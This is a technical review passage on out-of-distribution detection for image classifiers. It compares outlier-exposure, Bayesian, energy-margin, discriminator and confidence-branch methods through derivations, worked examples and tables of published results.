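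$$\log \mathrm{Dir}(u;\gamma p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Gamma(1+\gamma p_k) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first sum is the OE penalty again, with its sign reversed and K times the weight. The second term also favours equal probabilities, because log Γ is convex. Soft labels therefore act as a stronger OE penalty on outliers. Familiar images are a problem because their labels contain zeros, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers avoids the error, but Kristiadi and colleagues found that networks trained this way still classified less accurately on the harder datasets.

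Mixed labels avoid the zeros. Familiar images keep their ordinary class labels and the ordinary likelihood, and only outliers get the uniform vector and the Dirichlet likelihood:

$$\log p(D, D_{\mathrm{out}}\mid\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_y(x) + \sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{out}}}\log \mathrm{Dir}(u;\gamma p(x))$$

This assumes two processes, one that gives familiar images a class and another that gives outliers a probability vector. It is a strained description of the data, because every outlier has exactly the same vector. Raising γ, the precision of a Dirichlet distribution centred on u, can make that vector arbitrarily likely, so the best-fitting γ is infinite. The researcher therefore has to set γ by hand, and it then has much the same effect as the old λ.

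The last construction keeps ordinary class labels for everything and starts from the OE penalty. Each outlier enters the dataset K times, once with every label, so a teapot appears as a cat, as a dog and as a horse. The log-likelihood of these copies is

$$\log p(D_{\mathrm{out}}\mid\theta) = \sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{out}}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x) = -K\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{out}}}H(U;p(x))$$

The paper prints this expression with a minus sign on the left only, which would reward confident predictions on outliers. With the sign corrected, the expression is the OE objective times a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues treat the constant as tempering, which means raising a likelihood to a power to change its influence.

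It is doubtful that this is a model of data. If ten annotators picked labels for a teapot at random from ten classes, each class would come up exactly once with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%, yet the constructed dataset has this outcome for every outlier. The labels on the copies are chosen to give the desired answer but are treated as observations. The copies also make one picture count as ten observations, or a hundred with a hundred classes.

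Tempering can make each outlier count once, by raising its likelihood to the power 1/K, but the result is no longer a probability. It is the geometric mean of the class probabilities, which is 0.1 when ten classes are equally probable. The probabilities of the ten ordinary labels already add up to 1, so including the outcome "outlier" brings the total to 1.1. One could instead condition on which images are outliers, but then the outcome "outlier" is certain and carries no information about the weights. The paper's tempering factor also divides by the number of outliers, which, taken literally, would make the whole collection of outliers count as much as one familiar image.

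### How much of the gain is Bayesian

Kristiadi and colleagues combined each likelihood with a Laplace approximation over all layers, and separately with variational Bayes on the last layer. For the CIFAR datasets they used a WideResNet-16-4, a mid-sized image network. The training outliers were ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The six test sets for CIFAR-10 were house numbers, classrooms, CIFAR-100, clothing, uniform noise, and smooth noise made by scrambling and blurring familiar images. The CIFAR-100 averages match the five test sets in the paper's detailed results, which leave out house numbers.

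| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary network with OE | 22.8% | 54.0% |
| Laplace, no outliers | 53.6% | 81.3% |
| Laplace, none class | 20.1% | 47.4% |
| Laplace, soft labels | 38.5% | 60.9% |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 21.8% | 52.5% |
| Laplace, OE likelihood | 23.3% | 53.9% |
| Deep ensemble, no outliers | 32.3% | 73.3% |
| Deep ensemble, none class | 17.0% | 44.4% |

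The none class was the best of the four on both datasets and lowered the FPR95 of the Laplace network by more than 30 points. This supports the claim that Bayesian networks had lagged because they were trained without outliers. It is much weaker evidence that Bayesian inference helps when networks are trained with outliers. Without outliers, the Laplace network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The OE likelihood allows the most direct comparison because it uses the same loss with and without Bayesian inference. The two results differ by half a point on CIFAR-10 and a tenth of a point on CIFAR-100. Variational Bayes did worse on CIFAR-10, where all four versions accepted more outliers than ordinary OE did.

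The advantage of the none class over OE could come from the extra output or from the Laplace approximation. Testing a single ordinary network with a none class would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The ensemble result suggests that the extra output is responsible. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks, five here, that start from different random weights. Adding a none class nearly halved its FPR95 on CIFAR-10, from 32.3% to 17.0%, without a prior or an approximate posterior. Some researchers regard an ensemble as a crude Bayesian method, as Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from averaging over weights. Cyclical stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo, a sampling method that does approximate the posterior, reached 25.0% on CIFAR-10 and 43.0% on CIFAR-100 with a none class, which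 is worse than the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100.

The averages also depend heavily on artificial outliers. For CIFAR-100, adding a none class to the Laplace network cut the acceptance rate for uniform noise from 98.8% to zero and for smooth noise from 79.2% to 41.6%. These two test sets account for about four-fifths of the improvement in the average. For CIFAR-10 images, which are near outliers, the rate rose from 79.5% to 80.9%. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for CIFAR-10, the rate fell only from 61.4% to 59.6%, compared with 57.8% for ordinary OE.

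The paper's small error margins don't show whether differences of two or three points are real, because they come from five prediction runs and don't measure how much results vary when a network is retrained. The text results are also a reason for caution, because on TREC, a dataset of question types, the none class cut the FPR95 from 96.4% to zero but lowered classification accuracy from 75.9% to 43.4%.

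Bayesian inference might still help on inputs unlike both the familiar data and the training outliers, where the loss alone does not determine the prediction. In a two-dimensional demonstration, Kristiadi and colleagues drew outliers from a square around the familiar points. An ordinary network with OE was suitably uncertain inside the square but became overconfident far outside it, while the Laplace networks were less confident there.

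### Annotators who must agree

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, derived an outlier likelihood from the way people assemble image datasets. The creators of ImageNet, for example, had several people label each picture and kept it only if they agreed. The model supposes that S annotators label a picture independently, each choosing class y with the network's probability $p_y$. If all S agree, the picture enters the dataset with that label. Otherwise its label is undefined and the picture is thrown out. The probabilities are

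$$P(y\mid x) = p_y^S, \qquad P(\text{undefined}\mid x) = 1-\sum_{y=1}^{K}p_y^S$$

If a network gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the probability that ten annotators disagree is 0.998. This falls to 0.65 if the network gives one class a probability of 0.9, and to 0.10 at 0.99. Training on a familiar picture maximises $p_y^S$, which pushes the network towards one class. Training on an outlier maximises the probability that the annotators disagree, which is highest for a uniform prediction and zero for a completely certain one.

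Unlike the tempered OE likelihood, these probabilities add up to exactly 1, and the extra outcome needs no output of its own because its probability follows from the other K. The model also allows an outlier to resemble some classes more than others. If a ten-class network gives a picture a probability of 0.49 for each of two classes and 0.0025 for each of the other eight, ten annotators would almost never agree on a class. The undefined probability is therefore 0.998, and training can barely improve the likelihood. The OE penalty for the same prediction is 4.94, more than twice its minimum of 2.30, so training continues to move the prediction toward equal probabilities for all ten classes. Under this model, the network could keep dividing a school bus between truck and car, which was the aim of the softened labels in *AOE*.

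Some of the neatness goes when the model meets real training data. Wang and Aitchison did not have the pictures that annotators had rejected, so they used shrunken ImageNet pictures instead. ImageNet includes plenty of dogs and trucks, on which annotators would have agreed. The proportion of outliers in training is also arbitrary. To allow for this they added a learned bias c, which multiplies the odds of "undefined" by $e^c$. Writing v for the undefined probability above, it becomes

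$$P(\text{undefined}\mid x) = \frac{e^{c}v}{e^{c}v + 1 - v}$$

Setting c = 0 gives the original model. Choosing S = 10 is also an assumption, and it makes each familiar label count as ten. Wang and Aitchison made a matching adjustment to the plain Bayesian network in their comparison.

They trained a WideResNet-40-2 six times from different random seeds, drawing twelve sets of weights per run by Monte Carlo sampling. They scored all methods by the entropy of the averaged prediction. The AUROC on the two test sets with real images was:

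| Familiar data | Outliers | Plain Bayesian network | Ordinary OE | Curation likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | textures | 89.4% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 90.4% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | textures | 76.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 81.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |

The standard errors are at most 2.2 points, so the differences in favour of the curation likelihood are probably real. It separated the outliers perfectly when they were random noise or computer-generated blobs. For FPR95 with the roles reversed, the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. With textures as the outliers, the curation likelihood flagged 25.2% of CIFAR-10 images at that threshold, compared with 52.2% for OE and 37.6% for the plain Bayesian network.

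The cause of the improvement is less certain. The method differs from OE in its likelihood, its Bayesian inference and its tenfold weight on familiar labels, and the study did not test these changes separately. OE also performed unusually poorly in this study. Its AUROC was lower than the plain Bayesian network's on five of the ten combinations of familiar data and outliers, whereas in the experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues it accepted far fewer outliers than any Bayesian network trained without outliers. The study did not use either CIFAR dataset as outliers for the other, so the results don't cover near outliers of that kind.

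### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The entropy score in that experiment combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the right weights were known, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the weights, and more data can reduce it. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, write the epistemic part as the difference between two entropies, which rearranges to

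$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where H is entropy and I is the mutual information between the label and the weights. Take two sets of weights drawn from a posterior. If both give a picture 50% cat and 50% dog, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 99% cat and the other 99% dog, their average is again 50/50 and the total is again 0.69. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of only 0.06, so the remaining 0.64 is epistemic.

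Much of the Bayesian literature uses epistemic uncertainty to detect outliers, reasoning that plausible sets of weights should disagree far from the data. Training on outliers with a uniform target instead makes every plausible set of weights give the same flat prediction, which raises aleatoric uncertainty and removes the disagreement. A score based on mutual information alone would then rate such outliers as familiar. If the network has a none class, even total entropy can mislead, because it is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on "none". Using the probability of the none class as the score, or the highest probability among the real classes, avoids this problem.

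Wang and Aitchison argue that uncertainty about pictures without a valid label should be treated as aleatoric. A person who must call a radio either a cat or a dog knows what a radio is, but picks at random because neither label is right. This argument is convincing for a radio but less so for a fox, since someone who has seen only cats and dogs might be unsure what a fox is.

Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty*, object that uniform labels treat all outliers alike. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a printed digit and a photograph of an animal are both outliers, but the network may well classify the printed digit correctly. They therefore attach small Bayesian modules to an ordinary network and train the modules to vary more on outliers. For any one draw of the weights, this training pushes predictions on outliers away from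 uniform, and the uncertainty comes from disagreement between draws. To argue that this is still Bayesian inference, they divide the likelihood of the familiar data by a power of the likelihood of the outliers. This ratio has no upper limit, so it can't be the probability of any set of class labels.

Shen and colleagues tested how well uncertainty sorts inputs into three groups: handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs. Their method sorted 68.1% correctly, compared with 60.7% for a variational network with OE and 42.2% for ordinary OE. SDE-Net, an earlier method for estimating uncertainty, did almost as well, at 67.7%. In a second test on the CIFAR datasets, WOODS, an outlier-training method without Bayesian inference, reached 98.7%, compared with 86.3% for their method. The case for graded uncertainty may be sound, but these results don't show that it requires a Bayesian network.

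Raina and Schmah measured how much Bayesian inference helps when there are few familiar images and no outliers to train on. With 5,000 handwritten digits for training and pictures of clothing as test outliers, the entropy score had an AUROC of 79.3% for an ordinary network and 94.2% for a Bayesian one, although their classification accuracies were within a point of each other. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the Bayesian network led by about one point or less on each of the four test sets. Mutual information did much worse than total entropy on the same sets, with 56.4% against 96.9% on textures, so dropping the aleatoric part hurt detection even without outlier training.

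### Dirichlet prior networks and noise contrastive priors

A single network can also distinguish a known coin toss from ignorance if it outputs a distribution over predictions. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), Malinin and Gales had the network output the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution. Training uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to pull this distribution towards a sharp peak at the correct class for familiar inputs, and towards a flat distribution for training outliers. With three classes, α = (100, 100, 100) and α = (1, 1, 1) both average to one third per class, so MSP is the same for both. The first is concentrated near equal probabilities, which suits a familiar picture whose class is ambiguous, while the second gives every possible prediction the same density, which suits an outlier. Soft labels with a fixed precision γ can't express this difference.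 Malinin and Gales found that the spread of the Dirichlet distribution worked best for detecting outliers, especially with less distinct classes, while MSP worked best for finding misclassified inputs. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) points out that a perfectly sharp target is hard to optimise. Despite the name "Prior Networks", the loss does not provide a likelihood for a Bayesian neural network, because it measures the distance between two distributions and not the probability of any data.

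Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, returned to the prior but defined it over predictions. An ordinary Gaussian prior on weights does little to constrain the network's outputs away from the data. A noise contrastive prior adds noise to the inputs in each training batch and encourages a wide distribution of outputs at the resulting points. Hafner and colleagues report that this prevented overfitting outside the training data and improved on published results for predicting flight delays. The prior still depends on the training inputs, as Kristiadi and colleagues warned in their footnote, although one can reasonably believe before seeing any labels that predictions should be uncertain away from the data. The method needs no outlier collection, but a noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so for an image classifier the noise produces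 a covariate shift rather than a new class.

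## Energy margins, separate discriminators and what the losses estimate

The uniform penalty of Outlier Exposure (OE) depends only on the class probabilities, so it ignores the overall level of the logits. A network could use that level to indicate whether an input is familiar, without changing its prediction. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured this level with the energy score:

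$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Low energy suggests a familiar input. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 58.3 and the energy is −4.07. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities but an energy of 5.93. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit, which in the first case is −4.07 + 4 = −0.07. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy but a higher largest logit, so the two partly cancel in MSP. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave almost the same confidence for a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

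"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" claims that energy is aligned with the probability density of the data. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the classification loss. A gradient step directly on the logits does lower the energy of a correctly classified input, which may be why the score often works anyway. Used post hoc on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0%, but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

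### Training with two margins

To control the energy directly, Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the classification loss, using a collection of training outliers:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\mathrm{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\mathrm{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

The first term penalises familiar inputs with energy above $m_{\mathrm{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers with energy below $m_{\mathrm{out}}$. Suppose the margins are −6 and −2. A teapot with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy 2.07 below the outlier margin, so its penalty is 2.07², or about 4.27. Subtracting 2.07 from every logit would remove the penalty but leave the prediction at 93.6% cat. This would make the teapot easier to flag with the energy score, but not with MSP.

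Gradient descent instead lowers each logit in proportion to its class probability. The derivative of the teapot's penalty with respect to $z_k$ is $2(m_{\mathrm{out}}-E)\,p_k$, which is 3.87 for cat, 0.19 for dog and 0.07 for horse. With the weight of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used, a step of size 1 on the logits changes them to 3.61, 0.98 and −0.01. The energy rises to −3.71 and the probability of cat falls to 91.0%. The OE gradient is $p_k - 1/K$, so apart from a scale factor the two gradients differ only by a constant shared by all classes. Both losses therefore narrow the gaps between logits in the same proportions. The energy penalty also lowers all the logits, and it stops changing them once the energy reaches the margin, even if the prediction is still confident.

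Liu and colleagues chose margins of −23 for CIFAR-10, −27 for CIFAR-100 and −5 for the outliers. (The main text of the paper lists the candidate values under the wrong margins, but its appendix lists them correctly.) They also tried a single margin on the difference between familiar and outlier energies. The energies drifted even when their difference was stable, and training was more stable with two margins.

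Liu and colleagues fine-tuned WideResNets for 10 epochs with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers and compared the results with OE on six test sets. Average FPR95 fell from 8.5% with OE to 3.3% for CIFAR-10, and from 58.1% to 47.6% for CIFAR-100. More than half of the CIFAR-100 improvement came from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. It fell by four to seven points on each of the other five test sets. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the results don't show how much such differences vary between training runs.

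### A discriminator between familiar inputs and outliers

A more obvious approach is to train a binary discriminator, a network with one output d(x) that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log d(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[-\log(1-d(x))\big]$$

The discriminator can be a separate network, which makes some formal guarantees easier to prove, or an extra output on the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both. In their shared version, the K class outputs and the discriminator output have separate losses but use the same features up to the last layer. A none class instead shares one softmax with the real classes, so raising its probability lowers their total probability.

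A discriminator doesn't need class labels, which helps when labels are scarce. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained the shared discriminator on all the images, labelled and unlabelled. It accepted 28.4% of outliers on average, compared with 86.4% for OE, which could use only the labelled images. The classifier was also more accurate, at 86.7% compared with 72.5%.

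### What each loss estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared energy margins, a discriminator, a none class and OE by working out what each would learn if training minimised its loss perfectly.

Their comparison starts from the fact that AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks inputs. If one score is a strictly increasing function of another, both scores have the same AUROC and FPR95 on every test set. It is therefore enough to find each score at the optimum and check whether the scores rank inputs the same way.

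At an input x, the discriminator's loss is $-p_{\mathrm{in}}\log d - \lambda p_{\mathrm{out}}\log(1-d)$, where $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ are again the densities of familiar data and training outliers. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)} = r(x)$$

This is the same r that sets the balance between the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution under OE. It is the probability that x is familiar if outliers are λ times as common as familiar inputs.

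For the energy loss, the class probabilities and the energy separate. Any set of class probabilities is compatible with any energy, because adding a constant to all the logits changes only the energy. The classification loss therefore sets the probabilities to their true values $\pi_k$, and the hinge terms set the energy. Between the margins, the hinge terms contribute $p_{\mathrm{in}}(E-m_{\mathrm{in}})^2 + p_{\mathrm{out}}(m_{\mathrm{out}}-E)^2$, which is smallest at a weighted average of the margins:

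$$E^*(x) = r\,m_{\mathrm{in}} + (1-r)\,m_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here r has λ = 1. The energy always falls as r rises, so it ranks inputs the same way the discriminator does. A different λ would not change that ranking, since r always rises with the ratio $p_{\mathrm{in}}/p_{\mathrm{out}}$.

With a none class, the best prediction is 1 − r for "none" and $r\pi_k$ for each real class. This allows two scores, one from the probability of "none" and the other from the most likely real class:

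| Training | Score | Value at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Binary discriminator | d(x) | $r$ |
| Energy margins | −E(x) | $r(m_{\mathrm{out}}-m_{\mathrm{in}})-m_{\mathrm{out}}$ |
| None class | 1 minus the probability of "none" | $r$ |
| None class | largest probability among the real classes | $r\max_k\pi_k$ |
| OE | MSP | $1/K + r(\max_k\pi_k - 1/K)$ |

The discriminator, the energy and the probability of "none" all rank inputs in the same order, which does not depend on the classes. The other two scores also fall when the class is ambiguous. A discriminator or a none class can therefore separate the plush cat from the photograph of a tail, although both inputs have the same MSP under OE.

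Bitterwolf and colleagues give a starker example, a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is uniform. If the training outliers are poker chips, OE trains the network to make a uniform prediction for them too. MSP then can't separate photographs of the common side from photographs of poker chips, although a discriminator easily could.

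The same reasoning applies to models that estimate the density of familiar data. Because uniform noise has constant density, ranking inputs by their density under familiar data gives the same order as an optimal discriminator between familiar data and uniform noise. Telling photographs from noise requires little knowledge of what the photographs show. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, a discriminator trained against noise recognised noise perfectly but had an average AUROC of 45.9% on seven other test sets, slightly worse than chance. PixelCNN++, a likelihood model, reached only 57.1% on the same sets.

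### Where real networks depart from the optimum

The equivalence assumes that all methods use the same training outliers, that the network is flexible enough to represent the best output at every input, and that training finds it. It also assumes that the outlier distribution has some density everywhere, but real collections of photographs leave most of the space of possible images empty. Two methods with the same optimum can behave quite differently in those empty regions.

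Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the methods under closely matched conditions, using WideResNets, with OpenImages photos as outliers. They trained most networks for 100 epochs but fine-tuned the energy model for 10. The table shows averages over seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, from one training run per method. "Combined" means they computed r and the class probabilities from the network's outputs and put them into the OE formula above.

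| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MSP | 91.9% | 53.0% | 82.1% | 67.6% |
| OE, MSP | 97.3% | 15.2% | 90.4% | 35.0% |
| Energy margins | 93.2% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 35.9% |
| None class, r alone | 95.0% | 18.8% | 88.4% | 31.1% |
| None class, combined | 97.2% | 16.6% | 90.5% | 33.4% |
| Shared discriminator, r alone | 92.5% | 19.6% | 84.6% | 31.9% |
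| Shared discriminator, combined | 97.3% | 16.1% | 90.7% | 33.1% |
| Separate discriminator, r alone | 89.0% | 23.5% | 84.3% | 32.5% |
| Separate discriminator, combined | 96.4% | 21.4% | 89.0% | 41.9% |

OE, a none class and a shared discriminator are quite different objectives, but their AUROCs are within 0.4 points of one another when they use the same formula. This is good evidence that the formula matters more than the loss used to learn the quantities in it.

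The choice between r alone and a combined score matters more, and the better option depends on the test outliers. For CIFAR-100, r from the none class accepted only 11.6% of house numbers, compared with 37.3% for the combined score. But it accepted 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84.5%. The shared discriminator did even worse on CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 47.8%, below chance. OE reached 76.0% on them, no better than an ordinary network's 76.1%. The discriminator probably learned to tell CIFAR photographs from OpenImages photographs. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a discriminator trained on one is likely to mistake images from the other for in-distribution ones.

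Results with different training outliers support this explanation. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, the shared discriminator had an AUROC of 68.3% when the training outliers came from OpenImages and 94.8%, the same as OE, when they came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Class information adds little to r when the training outliers resemble the test outliers.

At the other extreme, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with house numbers as the only outliers. The shared discriminator recognised house numbers perfectly, but its average AUROC on other outliers was 58.5%. Combining it with the class probabilities raised that average to 90.2%. They also warn that a discriminator can learn accidental differences between datasets. If the familiar images and the outliers were resized by different methods, it can reach 100% training accuracy from the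 resizing alone and fail on everything else. For unknown outliers, they recommend $r\max_k\pi_k$ with either a none class or a shared discriminator.

Sharing features also departs from the ideal, in which each output would learn its target regardless of the others. Sharing improved the discriminator, and for CIFAR-100 it lowered the FPR95 of the combined score from 41.9% to 33.1%. It also changed the class outputs, even though their loss never included outliers. For CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of their MSP fell from 53.0% with ordinary training to 29.3%. But most of the benefit to the combined score came from the discriminator, because pairing the shared discriminator with an ordinary, separately trained classifier gave almost the same result.

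The equivalence also casts doubt on the large advantage that Liu and colleagues reported for energy margins over OE. Bitterwolf and colleagues reran the published networks from both papers, which were trained with 80 Million Tiny Images, on a different set of test outliers. For CIFAR-100, both networks had an average AUROC of 91.7%, and the energy network's FPR95 was two percentage points lower. The energy network was still clearly better on house numbers but worse on CIFAR-10 images. For CIFAR-10, OE was slightly ahead on both measures.

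### Later margin losses

Researchers have continued to propose new losses for the same outliers. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the observation that an OE network is sometimes more confident on an outlier than on a familiar input. Their method, MaCS, adds a penalty based on the difference in MSP. For a batch with N familiar inputs and N outliers, with MSP values $s_i^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $s_j^{\mathrm{out}}$, the penalty is

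$$\max(0,\,m-M), \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\,s_i^{\mathrm{in}}-s_j^{\mathrm{out}}\big)^2$$

As printed, this formula doesn't do what the paper describes. If an outlier has the higher MSP, the inner maximum and its gradient are both zero, so the penalty has no effect on the pairs it was meant to correct. It only widens the gap in pairs where the in-distribution input already has the higher MSP. Reversing the subtraction, as the paper's prose suggests, would be worse, because the penalty would then reward confidence on outliers. The formula also sums over N² pairs but divides by N, so with N = 128 and m = 0.5 the penalty disappears once the average squared gap reaches 0.004. The implementation may differ from the formula.

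With a fixed margin of 0.5, MaCS had a slightly lower false positive rate than OE on a WideResNet, at 5.1% against 6.2% for CIFAR-10 and 41.5% against 42.1% for CIFAR-100. (Tamang and colleagues describe the rate the other way round, as the share of familiar inputs flagged.) A margin of 0.8 lowered the CIFAR-100 rate to 37.5%, but they chose that margin using results on the test outliers. On a DenseNet, MaCS with the fixed margin did worse than OE, at 18.4% against 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and 56.9% against 52.7% for CIFAR-100. Its clearest gain was on shrunken ImageNet pictures, where the rate fell from 39.7% to 30.7%, though energy margins achieved 31.3%.

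For an ideal network, adding the MaCS penalty to OE would often make no difference. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero once M reaches m. If the best prediction under OE already satisfies this condition, it is also the best prediction under MaCS, and the two rank inputs identically. Any real improvement would then have to come from easier training, better generalisation or giving the outliers more weight. When Bitterwolf and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 2 in plain OE, its FPR95 for CIFAR-100 fell from 36.4% to 33.3%, a larger change than MaCS achieved with a fixed margin. A fair test of a new loss would therefore tune λ for OE as well.

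Results on text suggest that such practical differences can be substantial. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) trained classifiers of user requests with several outlier losses and compared them under the same detection scores. With MSP as the score, its margin loss beat an entropy loss by 6.0 points. This is consistent with the equivalence, which describes perfectly trained networks, because intent classifiers learn from limited data.

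On graphs, a new energy loss could help even an ideal network. In a graph of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, neighbours often belong to the same distribution. GNNSAFE, a 2023 method, therefore spreads each item's energy to its neighbours. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) points out that extreme energies then distort the scores nearby. The hinge loss permits such extremes because it puts no lower limit on the energy of familiar inputs. Suppose an outlier with an energy of −2 has a familiar neighbour at −6. Their average is −4, still higher than a typical familiar energy of −6. If the neighbour's energy is −60, the average is −31 and the outlier looks extremely familiar. Both −6 and −60 are optimal for a neighbour that never occurs among the outliers, and without averaging, either would rank that neighbour as familiar. Averaging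 makes the size of the energy matter as well as its rank, so the equivalence no longer applies, and limiting the energies could improve detection.

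## Auxiliary losses that need no outliers

The losses described so far need a collection of outliers, and their results depend heavily on which collection the researcher picks. Other methods change the training but use only the labelled data. They are harder to justify because their loss doesn't determine the prediction for any input far from that data, so each method depends on an assumption about how the network extrapolates.

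### A confidence branch

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, give the classifier an extra output c between 0 and 1, which serves as the detection score. During training, c controls how much of the correct label is mixed into the prediction:

$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p'_y - \lambda\log c$$

In the first formula, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. DeVries and Taylor compare the method to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose marks for each one. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. Without a hint (c = 1), the loss is 1.61. With c = 0.5, the mixed probability is 0.6 and the classification loss falls to 0.51, but the hint adds a penalty of 0.69λ. The hint therefore lowers the total loss if λ is below about 1.6. If the correct class had a probability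 of 0.9, the same hint would reduce the classification loss by only 0.05, and the total loss would fall only if λ were below about 0.08.

For a known $p_y$, setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of c:

$$c^* = \min\Big(1,\; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\Big)$$

With λ = 1, this is 1 whenever $p_y$ is at least 0.5, and 0.625 when $p_y$ is 0.2. The branch has to estimate c without seeing the label, so it learns to recognise familiar inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. It will detect outliers only if they resemble those difficult inputs. A strange or cluttered picture may resemble them, but a fox that shares all the features the network uses to recognise dogs is less likely to.

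At first the branch's output c drifted to 1 for every input during training, so DeVries and Taylor adjusted λ after each update to keep the average of −log c near a fixed budget. They gave hints on only half of each batch, because the network could otherwise rely on hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries. They also augmented the images heavily, since a network that classifies every training image correctly gives the branch no errors to learn from.

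On five pooled sets of photographs, an ordinary WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 36.1% using MSP, and the branch reduced this to 23.3%. DeVries and Taylor also compared the branch with ODIN, applying a similar input perturbation to both methods and tuning the perturbation's size on images from the test sources. The branch did better in five of six settings. The exception was a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where ODIN accepted 7.8% of outliers and the branch accepted 16.2%.

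In the Outlier Exposure (OE) study, Hendrycks and colleagues retested the branch and then fine-tuned it with real outliers, adding a loss that lowers c on them. The average AUROCs were:

| Familiar data | MSP | Confidence branch | Branch with OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 86.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 81.2% | 85.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.3% | 63.4% | 90.6% |

Real outliers improved the AUROC more than the branch did on all three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet the branch alone was worse than MSP, which suggests that classification errors are a poor substitute for outliers there.

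### Logit normalisation

Ordinary training continues to raise confidence after the network has learned the right answer. Doubling the logits 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 leaves the label as cat but raises its probability from 93.6% to 99.7%, and the loss falls from 0.066 to 0.003. More generally, if every logit is multiplied by s, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\Big[-\log p_y(sz)\Big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k - z_y$$

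where the probabilities $p_k$ are those of the scaled logits. The sum is a weighted average of the logits, so it can't exceed the largest one. If the correct class has the largest logit, the derivative is therefore negative unless all logits are equal, and scaling up always lowers the loss.

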